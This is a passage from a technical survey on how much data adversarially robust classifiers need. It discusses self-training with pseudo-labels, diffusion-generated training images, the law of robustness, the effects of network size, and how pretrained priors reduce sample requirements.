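The noise still averages out because each pseudo-label depends on an image's noise in only one direction, the one that the first classifier uses. In all other directions the noise is as random as before. Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal, and making up for this takes about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many images, where $p$ is the fraction of pseudo-labels that are wrong. This is 1.6 times as many if 10% are wrong, 9 times if a third are wrong and 100 times if 45% are wrong, and at 50% no signal is left. The theorem's constants are more conservative and require 72 times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones.

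### The 2019 experiments

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, taking them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection CIFAR-10 came from. Most images in that collection belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for those images and kept the 50,000 that scored highest for each of the ten. They also removed anything close to a test image.

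At a radius of 8/255, robust self-training reached 62.5% robust accuracy under the researchers' strongest attack. The same kind of adversarial training without the extra images reached 55.4%, and the best earlier network, which used adversarial pretraining on a large labelled dataset, reached 57.4%. The attacks in the third step were essential. When the researchers trained on the same pseudo-labelled images without them, standard accuracy was 96.4% but robust accuracy was zero.

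Nobody had labelled the extra images, so this doesn't show how much the missing labels matter. Both groups tested that by hiding labels they already had.

| Experiment | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | With extra images and pseudo-labels | With extra images and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled and 531,000 extra (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 extra (Uesato and colleagues) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
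| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 extra (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |

The radii and attacks differ between the two groups, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In every row, most of the gain comes from the extra images, and their true labels add less than two points. Carmon and colleagues also found that 8,000 labels plus the 500,000 web images gave better robust accuracy than all 50,000 labels alone.

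The returns diminish, though, with the first 100,000 web images giving about half the gain of the full 500,000. These experiments date from 2019 and use small photographs and images of house numbers, and later methods have far higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The hidden-label tests are still direct evidence that robustness mainly requires more inputs.

### A guarantee for every distribution

The saving in labels extends beyond data drawn from bell curves. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) prove a version of this result for every data distribution on which some classifier in the chosen set has zero robust error.

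Suppose an adversary may add two words to any email. If a filter marks a real email as spam but would mark it as legitimate with two more words, the filter can't be perfectly robust. We can check this without knowing the email's label. A learner that knew every possible email could therefore discard all such filters before seeing any labels, and would then only have to choose among the rest. In ordinary learning, without an adversary, unlabelled emails don't rule out any filters, because any filter under consideration could be correct.

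The number of labels depends on how rich the remaining set is. Let $v_{\mathrm{rob}}$ be the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way while giving each input the same label under all its allowed changes. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled examples needed for robust error $\tau$ with failure probability $\delta$ is then

$$\frac{v_{\mathrm{rob}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau}$$

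The number of unlabelled inputs is about what a robust learner would need if it had all the labels.

The dimension $v_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension, and it can be much smaller. For any number $n$, there is a set of classifiers for which robust learning from labelled data alone needs on the order of $n$ labels, but a constant number of labels is enough if the learner also has on the order of $n$ unlabelled inputs. Attias and colleagues point out that standard learning has no such gap.

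Their algorithm resembles robust self-training but has a different first step. It looks for a classifier with few errors, where an input also counts as an error if an allowed change to it could flip the classifier's answer. That classifier labels the unlabelled inputs, and a robust learner trains on the result. Any robust learner can do this last step, so using Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 method there would also remove the exponential dependence on the VC dimension from the known bounds on how much unlabelled data is needed.

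The guarantee gets much weaker if no classifier in the set is perfectly robust. When the best one has a robust error of 10%, the small number of labels guarantees only that the learner's error is at most about 30%. Getting close to 10% for every distribution may take as many labels as the known lower bound for fully labelled learning, even if the learner knows the whole distribution of inputs.

### Images from a generator

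Unlabelled images are not always available either. For a rare disease, a hospital may have no more scans. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, therefore generated images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. They trained it on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, and adversarially trained a new network on the generated and original images together.

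Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated images to raise robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 to 66.1%, up from 57.1%, the best earlier result without outside data. They measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, plus one further attack. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7% with 50 million images from a newer diffusion model.

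The best adversarial training was still based on the same recipe in February 2026, when Huang, Chen and Lin raised the result for a newer type of network from 71.3% to 72.0% (*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, 2026). They also tried the recipe on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, with two networks already pretrained at large scale. Adding 4 million generated images raised the networks' robust accuracy by about 3 and 5 points, so pretraining had not made the extra images redundant.

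These experiments use all of the original labels but avoid the need to collect new photographs, which is a different saving from that of self-training.

### Where the information comes from

A generator trained on only 50,000 labelled images can't add new information about cats or trucks. In the two-Gaussian model, the lower bound also applies to methods that train a generator and learn from its output.

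Unlabelled and generated data help on photographs, partly because a generator builds in assumptions about how images vary. Even crude assumptions are useful. Gowal and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the pixels of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from these curves. Mixing them with the original images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

A diffusion model fills the gaps between the training images much better. The same researchers took 10,000 of its images and used another network's features to find the most similar picture to each one. It was a training image in 29% of cases and an unseen test image in another 29%. With mixup, a common method that blends pairs of training images, the figures were 90% and 4%, so blending mostly repeats what the network has already seen.

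Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the generator itself contains useful information. They trained a classifier to match its internal features on attacked images to those of a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. This raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without any generated images. In a separate test with a million generated images, matching the features of an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images instead gave a worse result than no matching. Learning to generate images therefore seems to matter, not just exposure to noise. The generator acts as a prior, although it has no outside data.

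Generated images also help adversarial training make better use of the original images. Without generated images, Wang and colleagues' network reached 54.4% robust accuracy early in training, then fell to 45.3% as it memorized the training set. With 500,000 generated images, it reached 62.8% and stayed there.

Generated images can add new information if the generator was trained on data outside the classifier's training set. Wang and colleagues compared generators trained on TinyImageNet and on ImageNet, of which TinyImageNet is a subset. Robust accuracy on TinyImageNet was 21.6% with no generated images, 23.4% with images from the TinyImageNet generator and 31.3% with images from the ImageNet generator. Most of the gain with the ImageNet generator therefore comes from its extra training data, which reaches the classifier through the generated images.

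### How good the labels and images must be

Pseudo-labels can improve robust accuracy even when many of them are wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained their first classifier on fewer and fewer examples, until it was wrong on 48% of images. Robust accuracy hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. Standard accuracy fell much more, by about 0.8 points for each extra point of error in the pseudo-labels. Results were similar with generated images. The larger network of Gowal and colleagues reached 59.8% robust accuracy with a first classifier that was only 74% accurate, compared with 63.6% with one that was 96% accurate.

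Irrelevant images can do more harm. Uesato and colleagues also used 80 Million Tiny Images, but they ranked the images by the confidence of a classifier that had no "none of these" class. Adding the top 200,000 images raised robust accuracy under their strongest attack from 52.6% to 53.4%, but adding the top 500,000 lowered it to 49.0%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of images that didn't belong to any of the classes. Carmon and colleagues improved robust accuracy with 500,000 images from the same source, perhaps because their filter was better.

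In the two-Gaussian model, an irrelevant image adds noise but no signal. If only a share $\alpha$ of the images is relevant, self-training needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many images in total as it would if all were relevant. When half are relevant, it needs four times as many images, including twice as many relevant ones.

Generated images also have to resemble real ones, at least roughly. When Wang and colleagues stopped their diffusion model after 5 steps instead of 20, the images were further from real data on a standard measure, and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. Once images are roughly realistic, better scores on such measures don't guarantee better training. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, one generator scored better than their diffusion model but gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy, possibly because it had memorized some of its training images.

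A larger classifier can make better use of poor data. In one test, Gowal and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 99% blurry images and 1% realistic ones from all ten classes. The largest network's robust accuracy was 17 points higher than the smallest's. Size mattered much less when all the training images were realistic.

### The price in compute

All these extra images have to go through adversarial training. At a fixed network size and training length, Wang and colleagues gained less than 2 points from increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million. Their 70.7% result required a larger network and 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, ten times as many epochs as the best earlier network of that size had used without generated data. Training the generator and producing the images took additional compute.

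Some of this can be avoided by selecting which extra images to train on. The method in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) keeps mainly images close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change is most likely to change the predicted class, and adds some easier ones to prevent overfitting. On SVHN, a tenth of the generated images gave about the same robust accuracy as the full set, and total training time fell to about a quarter. Across the paper's image benchmarks, the best versions of the method needed 5 to 10 times less extra data.

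## Do more parameters help by themselves?

A larger pretrained model has more capacity, meaning it can represent more complicated functions, and it has usually learned more from pretraining. To isolate the effect of capacity, theorists study models that have learned nothing about the task beforehand.

More parameters don't always reduce the need for data. In the two-Gaussian model, Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of training examples holds for classifiers of any size. But a network can be too small to become robust, however many examples it trains on, and much of the theory is about how large it has to be.

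### The law of robustness

One way to measure robustness is by how quickly a network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $\Lambda$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\Lambda\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose a network gives cats positive scores and dogs negative ones. If $\Lambda=2$ and a cat photo scores 0.6, no change shorter than 0.3 can bring the score down to zero. If $\Lambda=20$, a change of 0.03 might be enough.

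Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small network can't fit noisy data smoothly. Take $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each and labels between −1 and 1. The labels are partly random, and $\sigma^2$ is now the average variance of a label given its input. Even a perfect predictor has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, so a network with a clearly lower training error has fitted some of the noise. If a network with $p$ parameters does this, then with high probability

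$$\Lambda\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $c$ depends on $\sigma$ and on how far the training error is below the noise level. Merely fitting $n$ labels takes only about $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays the same as $n$ and $d$ grow takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with one fixed function and labels of −1 or +1 chosen by coin flips. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional bell curves and spheres, among others. A smooth function then has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can't often equal both −1 and +1. The rarer of these two values occurs with probability at most about $e^{-d/\Lambda^2}$. Since roughly half of the labels are −1 and half are +1, the chance that the function fits all of them is at most about $e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$.

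A network with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent about $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about

$$e^{p}\cdot e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$$

This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/\Lambda^2$, which rearranges to the law.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the law gives these minimum values:

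| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 154 million | 1 |

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, so the relevant dimension is probably smaller than 3,072. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law also holds with a smaller "effective dimension", but they call their comparison with real data highly speculative. For the 60,000 digits of MNIST, they replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and so predict that roughly 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

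For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that a robust network needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. Multiplying 40 by the 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. The prediction therefore depends heavily on a dimension that is hard to measure.

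### Why a smooth fit is not enough

The law sets a minimum network size for a given dataset. It doesn't imply that a larger network needs less data, or that a network above the minimum will be robust on new inputs.

An example by Bubeck and Sellke shows how wide this gap can be. Their function uses $n(d+1)$ parameters to store every training input with its label. It outputs the stored label at each training input and falls smoothly to zero at a distance of 1. Random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so the function fits all the labels and is smooth. But a new input is also almost always more than 1 away from every stored input, so the function outputs zero whatever the new input's label is.

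The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and note that earlier experiments had found that early stopping improves robustness. The law still applies to a small network trained to copy a large one, unless the large network is exponentially large.

### Dropping the assumption about the inputs

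Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and they prove the weaker bound

$$\Lambda\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac np}$$

For CIFAR-10, this bound allows for a smooth fit with about 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million, but doesn't prove that one exists. It is weaker than the original law because it has to hold for every distribution, including easy ones. The original law still applies to inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues point out that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. This is consistent with their bound, but also with the original law if the effective dimension is about 20.

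They also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters at all:

$$\Lambda\ \ge\ c\,n^{1/d}$$

Adding examples to a bounded region brings neighbouring examples closer together. A function that fits their noisy labels then has to change faster between them, and a larger network can't prevent this. The effect is small in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, the minimum rate of change for 50,000 examples is about 3 in 10 dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072.

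Wu and colleagues show that, for some distributions, any learner restricted to functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant, such as 1, needs a number of examples exponential in $d$ to get a low error even on unaltered inputs. This holds for networks of every size.

### From smoothness to robust test error

Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between smooth fitting and robust test error as "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to make this link. Suppose the training error is $\sigma^2-\kappa$, which is $\kappa$ below the noise level. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$, which limits the robust training error. The robust test error is at least $\sigma^2$, because nobody can predict the noise in new labels. The gap between them is therefore at least

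$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\kappa}+\Lambda\varepsilon\right)^2$$

For example, if the noise level is 0.25, the training error is 0.16 and $\Lambda\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the gap is at least 0.05. Without an attack, the same formula gives 0.09. The guaranteed gap comes from fitting noise, and it shrinks under attack because the bound on the robust training error rises. The formula doesn't show that a less smooth function has a higher robust test error.

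More and colleagues then use this gap to derive lower bounds on $\Lambda$. Their global bound covers all smooth functions and grows as $n^{1/d}$, as in the work of Wu and colleagues. Their local bound, which covers only functions with a low robust loss, also depends on the radius and on $\sqrt{r/n}$, where $r$ limits the average squared loss. They conclude that the order of the bound changes at the local scale.

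The loss limit $r$ is never more than 16, so in three or more dimensions $\sqrt{r/n}$ soon becomes negligible next to another term in the same formula, $n^{-1/d}$. At a fixed radius, the local bound levels off at a value proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ as the data grow, while the global bound keeps rising. The global bound applies to all functions, so for large datasets it is the stronger bound even for functions with a low loss. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, and the paper has no experiments, so whether a larger network has a lower robust test error remains open.

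### How large a robust network may have to be

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study classification errors directly, without using smoothness. They find that robustness on the training set takes fairly few parameters. If the perturbation radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes, $nd$ parameters are enough for zero robust training error, up to logarithmic factors.

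The number of parameters needed for robust fitting depends on the perturbation radius. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, divide the radius by half the distance between the closest examples from different classes. When this ratio is small enough, robust fitting needs only about $\sqrt n$ parameters, the same as ordinary fitting. But for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, their proof requires a ratio below about 1 in 14 million. At a ratio of one half, some datasets of that size require at least 768 units in the network's first layer, which gives that layer at least 2.4 million weights.

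Robustness on new inputs can require far more parameters. Li and colleagues construct a dataset that looks easy to classify. A three-dimensional example is a 10 × 10 grid of points, each just above or below a flat horizontal sheet. Points above the sheet are positive and points below it are negative, so the sheet classifies every point correctly. But an adversary can push any point through the sheet, so a robust boundary has to bulge down below each positive point and up above each negative one.

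With 100 positions there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns of bulges. In $d$ dimensions the grid has $10^{d-1}$ positions. Li and colleagues prove that for some patterns, only a network whose size is exponential in $d$ can have a low robust error. With 3,072 dimensions, their bound is more than $10^{500}$ parameters, ignoring constants. The result holds for any type of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters, which includes standard neural networks.

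Even a network of this size, which can represent the right boundary, would need a huge amount of data to learn it if the pattern were random. A training example shows which way the boundary should bulge at its own position but not at any other. If the training data miss 40 of the 100 positions in the three-dimensional example, the learner has to guess at those 40, so its expected robust error is at least 20%, whatever the size of the network.

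The separated data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem because the gap between the classes leaves room for a robust flat boundary. In the grid dataset, the points are far from each other but almost touch the flat boundary.

Real images may also be easier because they vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about 10 numbers can describe an MNIST digit. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface within the $d$-dimensional pixel space, a network whose size is exponential in roughly $k$ instead of $d$ is enough for robust generalization. Some data on such a surface still require a network whose size grows exponentially in $k$. This result assumes that altered inputs also stay on the surface, but an attacker who can change every pixel separately can usually leave it.

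### When extra parameters do harm

A network can be large enough to represent a robust function and still learn a worse one than a smaller network would. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculate when this happens in a simplified two-layer network. The first layer computes $N$ fixed random features of the input, and adversarial training adjusts only the second layer's weights. The target is a linear function of the input, sometimes with added noise.

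Without an attack, the test error is lowest when the number of features is unlimited. With three examples per input dimension, no noise and an attack radius of up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest when the number of features is somewhat above the number of examples, and it rises as more features are added. At a radius of 1 or more, no network size does better than always answering zero. A radius of 1 is large here, since it can move the true answer by a full standard deviation. But even at a radius of 0.1, with 100 examples per dimension, the robust error in one setting rises steadily with the ratio of features to examples.

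This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a small model can be smooth if it leaves some training error. Their model also has less to gain from size than an ordinary network, because it can't learn better features and the true function is linear.

Fitting the training data exactly can be harmful even when the labels contain no noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study linear regression with more input dimensions than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and ordinary gradient training finds the shortest one. They compare this solution with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so leaves some training error.

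Let $a$ be the squared error of the learned weights along the true direction, and let $b$ be the squared length of the part that points in irrelevant directions. The adversary may change the input only in ways that leave the true answer the same, so it can exploit only the irrelevant part. The robust error is

$$a+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b+\sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b\,(a+b)}$$

With two dimensions per example and a radius of 0.4, the perfect fit has $a=b=0.25$, a standard error of 0.50 and a robust error of 0.77. A ridge penalty of 0.2 raises $a$ to 0.33 and lowers $b$ to 0.19. The standard error rises to 0.52, but the robust error falls to 0.75. With eight dimensions per example, the robust error of the perfect fit is 1.09, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

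A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more dimensions. But Donhauser and colleagues found that adversarially trained linear classifiers also benefit from not fitting the training data perfectly, as do small neural networks that tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, where stopping training early improved robust accuracy.

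Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that any model, including any neural network, that fits noisy labels almost perfectly has a higher worst-case robust error than necessary. Such a model can have narrow spikes at its noisy training examples. New inputs rarely land on a spike by chance, so the standard error can still be low, but an adversary can move a nearby input onto one. In one simulation with 80 examples and one input dimension, an attack of radius 0.05 raised the median error from 0.07 to 0.16 for a smooth method and from 0.09 to 0.83 for a method that fitted every example exactly.

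More data add more spikes, which can make the problem worse. But the adversary can use a spike only if it is within reach, and in high dimensions spikes rarely are. If 50,000 examples were spread evenly over a 10-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the adversary could change each coordinate by up to 8/255, only about one new input in 20 million would have a training example within reach. Image data are not spread evenly, so spikes may matter more for them, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool.

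Results on whether size helps or hurts differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Bubeck and Sellke require the network to fit noisy labels closely, which a small network can't do smoothly. Li and colleagues consider the best network of each size, so adding parameters can never hurt. Hassani and Javanmard consider the network that unpenalized adversarial training finds, which can get worse as the number of features grows. In practice, the effect of extra parameters therefore also depends on any weight penalty, when training stops, and the initial weights, which pretraining changes.

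## When does a pretrained prior reduce the data needed?

Pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed for robustness if it supplies information the learner would otherwise have to get from those examples. In the two-Gaussian model, that information is the direction in which the average images of the two classes differ. Schmidt and colleagues prove their lower bound for a direction drawn completely at random, so the bound doesn't apply to a learner that already partly knows the direction.

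Suppose pretraining has given the learner a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the true one. The pixels of its best estimate of the average image then have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so about one pixel in ten exceeds a radius of 0.5. The adversary in the proof can no longer cancel the whole estimate, even before the learner has seen any task examples.

### What a prior is worth in examples

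The earlier example had a million pixels and noise of $\sigma=15$. Turning its cosine formula around shows how many training images a pretrained direction is worth. If its cosine with the true direction is $\cos\alpha_0$, it is worth

$$n_0=\sigma^2\,\frac{\cos^2\alpha_0}{1-\cos^2\alpha_0}$$

images. (Like the example itself, this arithmetic is not from a paper.) If the error in the pretrained direction is independent of the noise in the task examples, the learner can average the two, counting the pretrained direction as $n_0$ images. With $n$ task examples, the result is as accurate as $n+n_0$ examples without pretraining.

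| Cosine of the pretrained direction | Worth in examples | Still needed at $\varepsilon=0.25$ | Still needed at $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 14 | about 53 |
| 0.1 | 2 | about 11 | about 50 |
| 0.2 | 9 | about 4 | about 43 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 0 | about 30 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 0 | about 10 |
| 0.44 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

A rough prior is worth little. Doubling the cosine from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 7 examples, and doubling it again adds 34.

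In this model, a better prior mainly reduces the extra data needed for robust generalization. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 gives ordinary images an average score of 300, which is 20 standard deviations above zero, so it classifies them almost perfectly without any task examples. This saves only one example, because standard generalization needs only one without pretraining. The same direction fails against an attack of radius 0.5, which lowers the score by about 400. To withstand the attack, the learner still needs about 30 examples, 23 fewer than without pretraining.

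### When the prior's errors do not cancel

Suppose four pretrained models each provide a direction with a cosine of 0.3. If their errors are independent, averaging the directions cancels much of the error, and the average is worth 89 examples. If the models all make the same error, perhaps because they learned from the same web photographs, the average is worth 22 examples, the same as any one of the directions.

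More pretraining data from the same source has the same limit. As the data grow, the pretrained direction converges to the correct direction for the pretraining task. If that direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the correct one for the new task, the prior is worth at most 22 examples, however much pretraining data there is. Task examples can correct this kind of error only if they don't contain the same bias. If dogs appear mostly on grass in both the pretraining photographs and the task examples, an average of the two estimates will still associate dogs with grass.

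A learner must also weight its prior correctly. Suppose the direction with a cosine of 0.3 is worth 22 examples, but the learner weights it as 200. At a radius of 0.5, the learner then needs about 117 task examples to outweigh the error, more than twice as many as it would need with no prior.

### How scale reduces ordinary data needs

Researchers have measured what pretraining is worth in examples for real networks, though only on ordinary inputs. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them to predict Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the additional Python data that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. When Python data were scarce, it followed

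$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,0.18}\,p^{\,0.38}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $p$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is a constant.

In the Gaussian example, the pretrained direction was worth 22 examples regardless of how many task examples the learner had. Here the value of pretraining grows slowly with the amount of fine-tuning data and faster with model size. A model with ten times as many parameters transfers about 2.4 times as much data from the same fine-tuning set, or the same amount from about 1/130 of the fine-tuning data, because $10^{0.38/0.18}$ is about 130. When Python data were plentiful, pretraining could make small models slightly worse than training from scratch, much as giving a prior too much weight can make a learner's estimates worse.

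A possible reason for the saving is that a good pretrained model needs only a simple adjustment. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how simple. They froze a pretrained model's weights $\theta_0$ and allowed only changes of the form

$$\theta=\theta_0+Mz$$

where $M$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a short list of numbers to train. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $z$ that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. To recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing, the language model RoBERTa-Base, with about 125 million parameters, needed roughly 900 numbers. RoBERTa-Large, with about 355 million, needed roughly 200.

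Their bound on the gap between training and test error is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is now the intrinsic dimension and $n$ is the number of examples. The number of examples that guarantees a given gap is therefore proportional to the intrinsic dimension, not to the parameter count. Such bounds come from counting the different models that fine-tuning could produce, so the same argument would work for robust error. But a small intrinsic dimension for ordinary accuracy doesn't imply a small one for robustness, which may require larger changes to the pretrained weights.

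*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) describes conditions under which pretraining improves the rate at which error falls as task examples are added. Earlier theory typically bounded the error by a sum such as $m^{-a}+n^{-b}$, with $m$ pretraining examples and $n$ task examples. In that formula, more pretraining data shrinks the first term but doesn't change how quickly the second term falls as $n$ grows.

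They split a pretrained network into a feature extractor and a head, which turns features into predictions, and train a small adapter between the two. Suppose that an adapter with $J$ parameters can get within about $J^{-b}$ of the ideal one, so a larger $b$ means that a simpler adapter is enough. If the head is smooth, the expected squared error after $n$ task examples is at most of order

$$n^{-2b/(2b+1)}$$

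up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples when $b=\tfrac12$, 1,000 when $b=1$ and about 320 when $b=2$.

Fukuchi and colleagues assume that $b$ rises with more pretraining data, and they leave open how to train a model that satisfies this assumption. Their experiments offer some support. They adapted two similar image networks, with 26 million and 68 million parameters, to clip-art pictures. The larger network did best with a one-layer adapter, while the smaller one needed a deeper adapter. Results were similar when they connected image encoders with 86 million and 303 million parameters to a small language model. These experiments compare adapter depth, not the number of examples.

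None of these results concerns worst-case inputs. Fukuchi and colleagues' theorem requires the head to be smooth, but not the feature extractor. Its guarantee for ordinary images would therefore hold even if a tiny change to an image could completely change its features.

### Pretraining on many attacked tasks

Adversarial pretraining can teach a model which kinds of evidence an attacker can easily fake. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies whether this knowledge carries over to new tasks that the model learns only from demonstrations in its prompt.

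Each task has two Gaussian classes with labels $y=\pm1$, and each input has the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

Here $a$ is a list of $d$ features, and $U$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that sets each feature's direction in the input space. All tasks share $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which describe how strong and how noisy the features are, but each task has its own $U$, drawn uniformly at random. The model can therefore learn the features' strength and noise from pretraining, but it can learn their directions in a new task only from the demonstrations.

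The model is a linear transformer, a simplified transformer whose attention layers lack softmax. It trains on $T$ tasks, each with $n$ unaltered demonstrations and one query, the input it has to classify. The adversary can move the query by a straight-line distance of up to $R$, where $R$ is less than the length of $\mu$.

In the simplest case, where the noise in different features is independent, the best possible classifier weights feature $i$ by

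$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{v_i+c}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength and $v_i$ is the variance of its noise. The constant $c$ is zero without an attack and grows with $R$.

For example, suppose one feature has strength 1 and variance 1, while another has strength 0.1 and variance 0.01 (invented numbers). Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature is weak but very reliable. If $R$ is about 0.51, then $c=1$ and the best weights are 0.5 and about 0.1. The strong feature now gets about five times as much weight, because the adversary can easily reverse the weak one.

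| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 8% | 99% |
| Best under an attack of radius 0.51 | 15% | 31% |

A sufficiently deep linear transformer learns the second kind of weighting if it trains on attacked queries. Kumano proves that its robust error on a new task then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1n$$

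with high probability. The bound goes to zero only if both $T$ and $n$ grow, so in this guarantee more pretraining tasks can't make up for a lack of demonstrations. The learner needs no attacked examples of the new task and no further adversarial training. Attacks still add to the compute for pretraining, but that happens once and many tasks can benefit.

In the proof's construction, $r$ layers are enough to produce the best weights, where $r$ is the number of different noise levels among the features that carry signal. With one layer, the construction can weight features only by their strength. Each extra layer lets it take the noise levels into account in a more complicated way. The full $r$ layers are not always necessary, since two layers came close to the lowest possible robust error in a simulation with $r=10$.

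### When ordinary pretraining is enough

If $r$ is at least 2, ordinary pretraining fails in this setting even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. The model correctly learns to divide each feature's strength by its noise, but this rule is wrong under attack. The demonstrations can't correct it because they are unaltered and contain no information about the adversary.

If $r=1$, all informative features are equally noisy. Dividing them all by $v$ or by $v+c$ changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction, so the standard and robust classifiers are the same. Ordinary pretraining then also achieves the lowest possible robust error.

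The same condition determines whether robustness reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. When $r\ge2$, the adversarially pretrained model has a higher error on these inputs than the best standard classifier, and no amount of data removes the difference.

The theorem on adversarial pretraining assumes that training finds the best weights, which ordinary gradient methods may not do. Kumano proves that, for two layers and $r\le2$ and under some further conditions, an idealized form of gradient descent finds the best weights when it trains only part of the last layer.

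### Why the demonstrations are still needed

Kumano finds that a linear transformer needs more demonstrations for robust prediction than for standard prediction, even after perfect adversarial pretraining. One demonstration is enough to get within a fixed amount of the lowest possible error in standard prediction, but robust prediction needs on the order of $\sqrt d$. This lower bound holds for the best possible weights at any depth, so neither more pretraining nor more layers can avoid it.

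The extra data is still needed because pretraining provides no information about the directions in a new task. These directions are uniformly random, so a guess made before seeing the demonstrations has a cosine similarity of about zero with the correct one. In the earlier calculation, such a prior does not reduce the number of examples needed.

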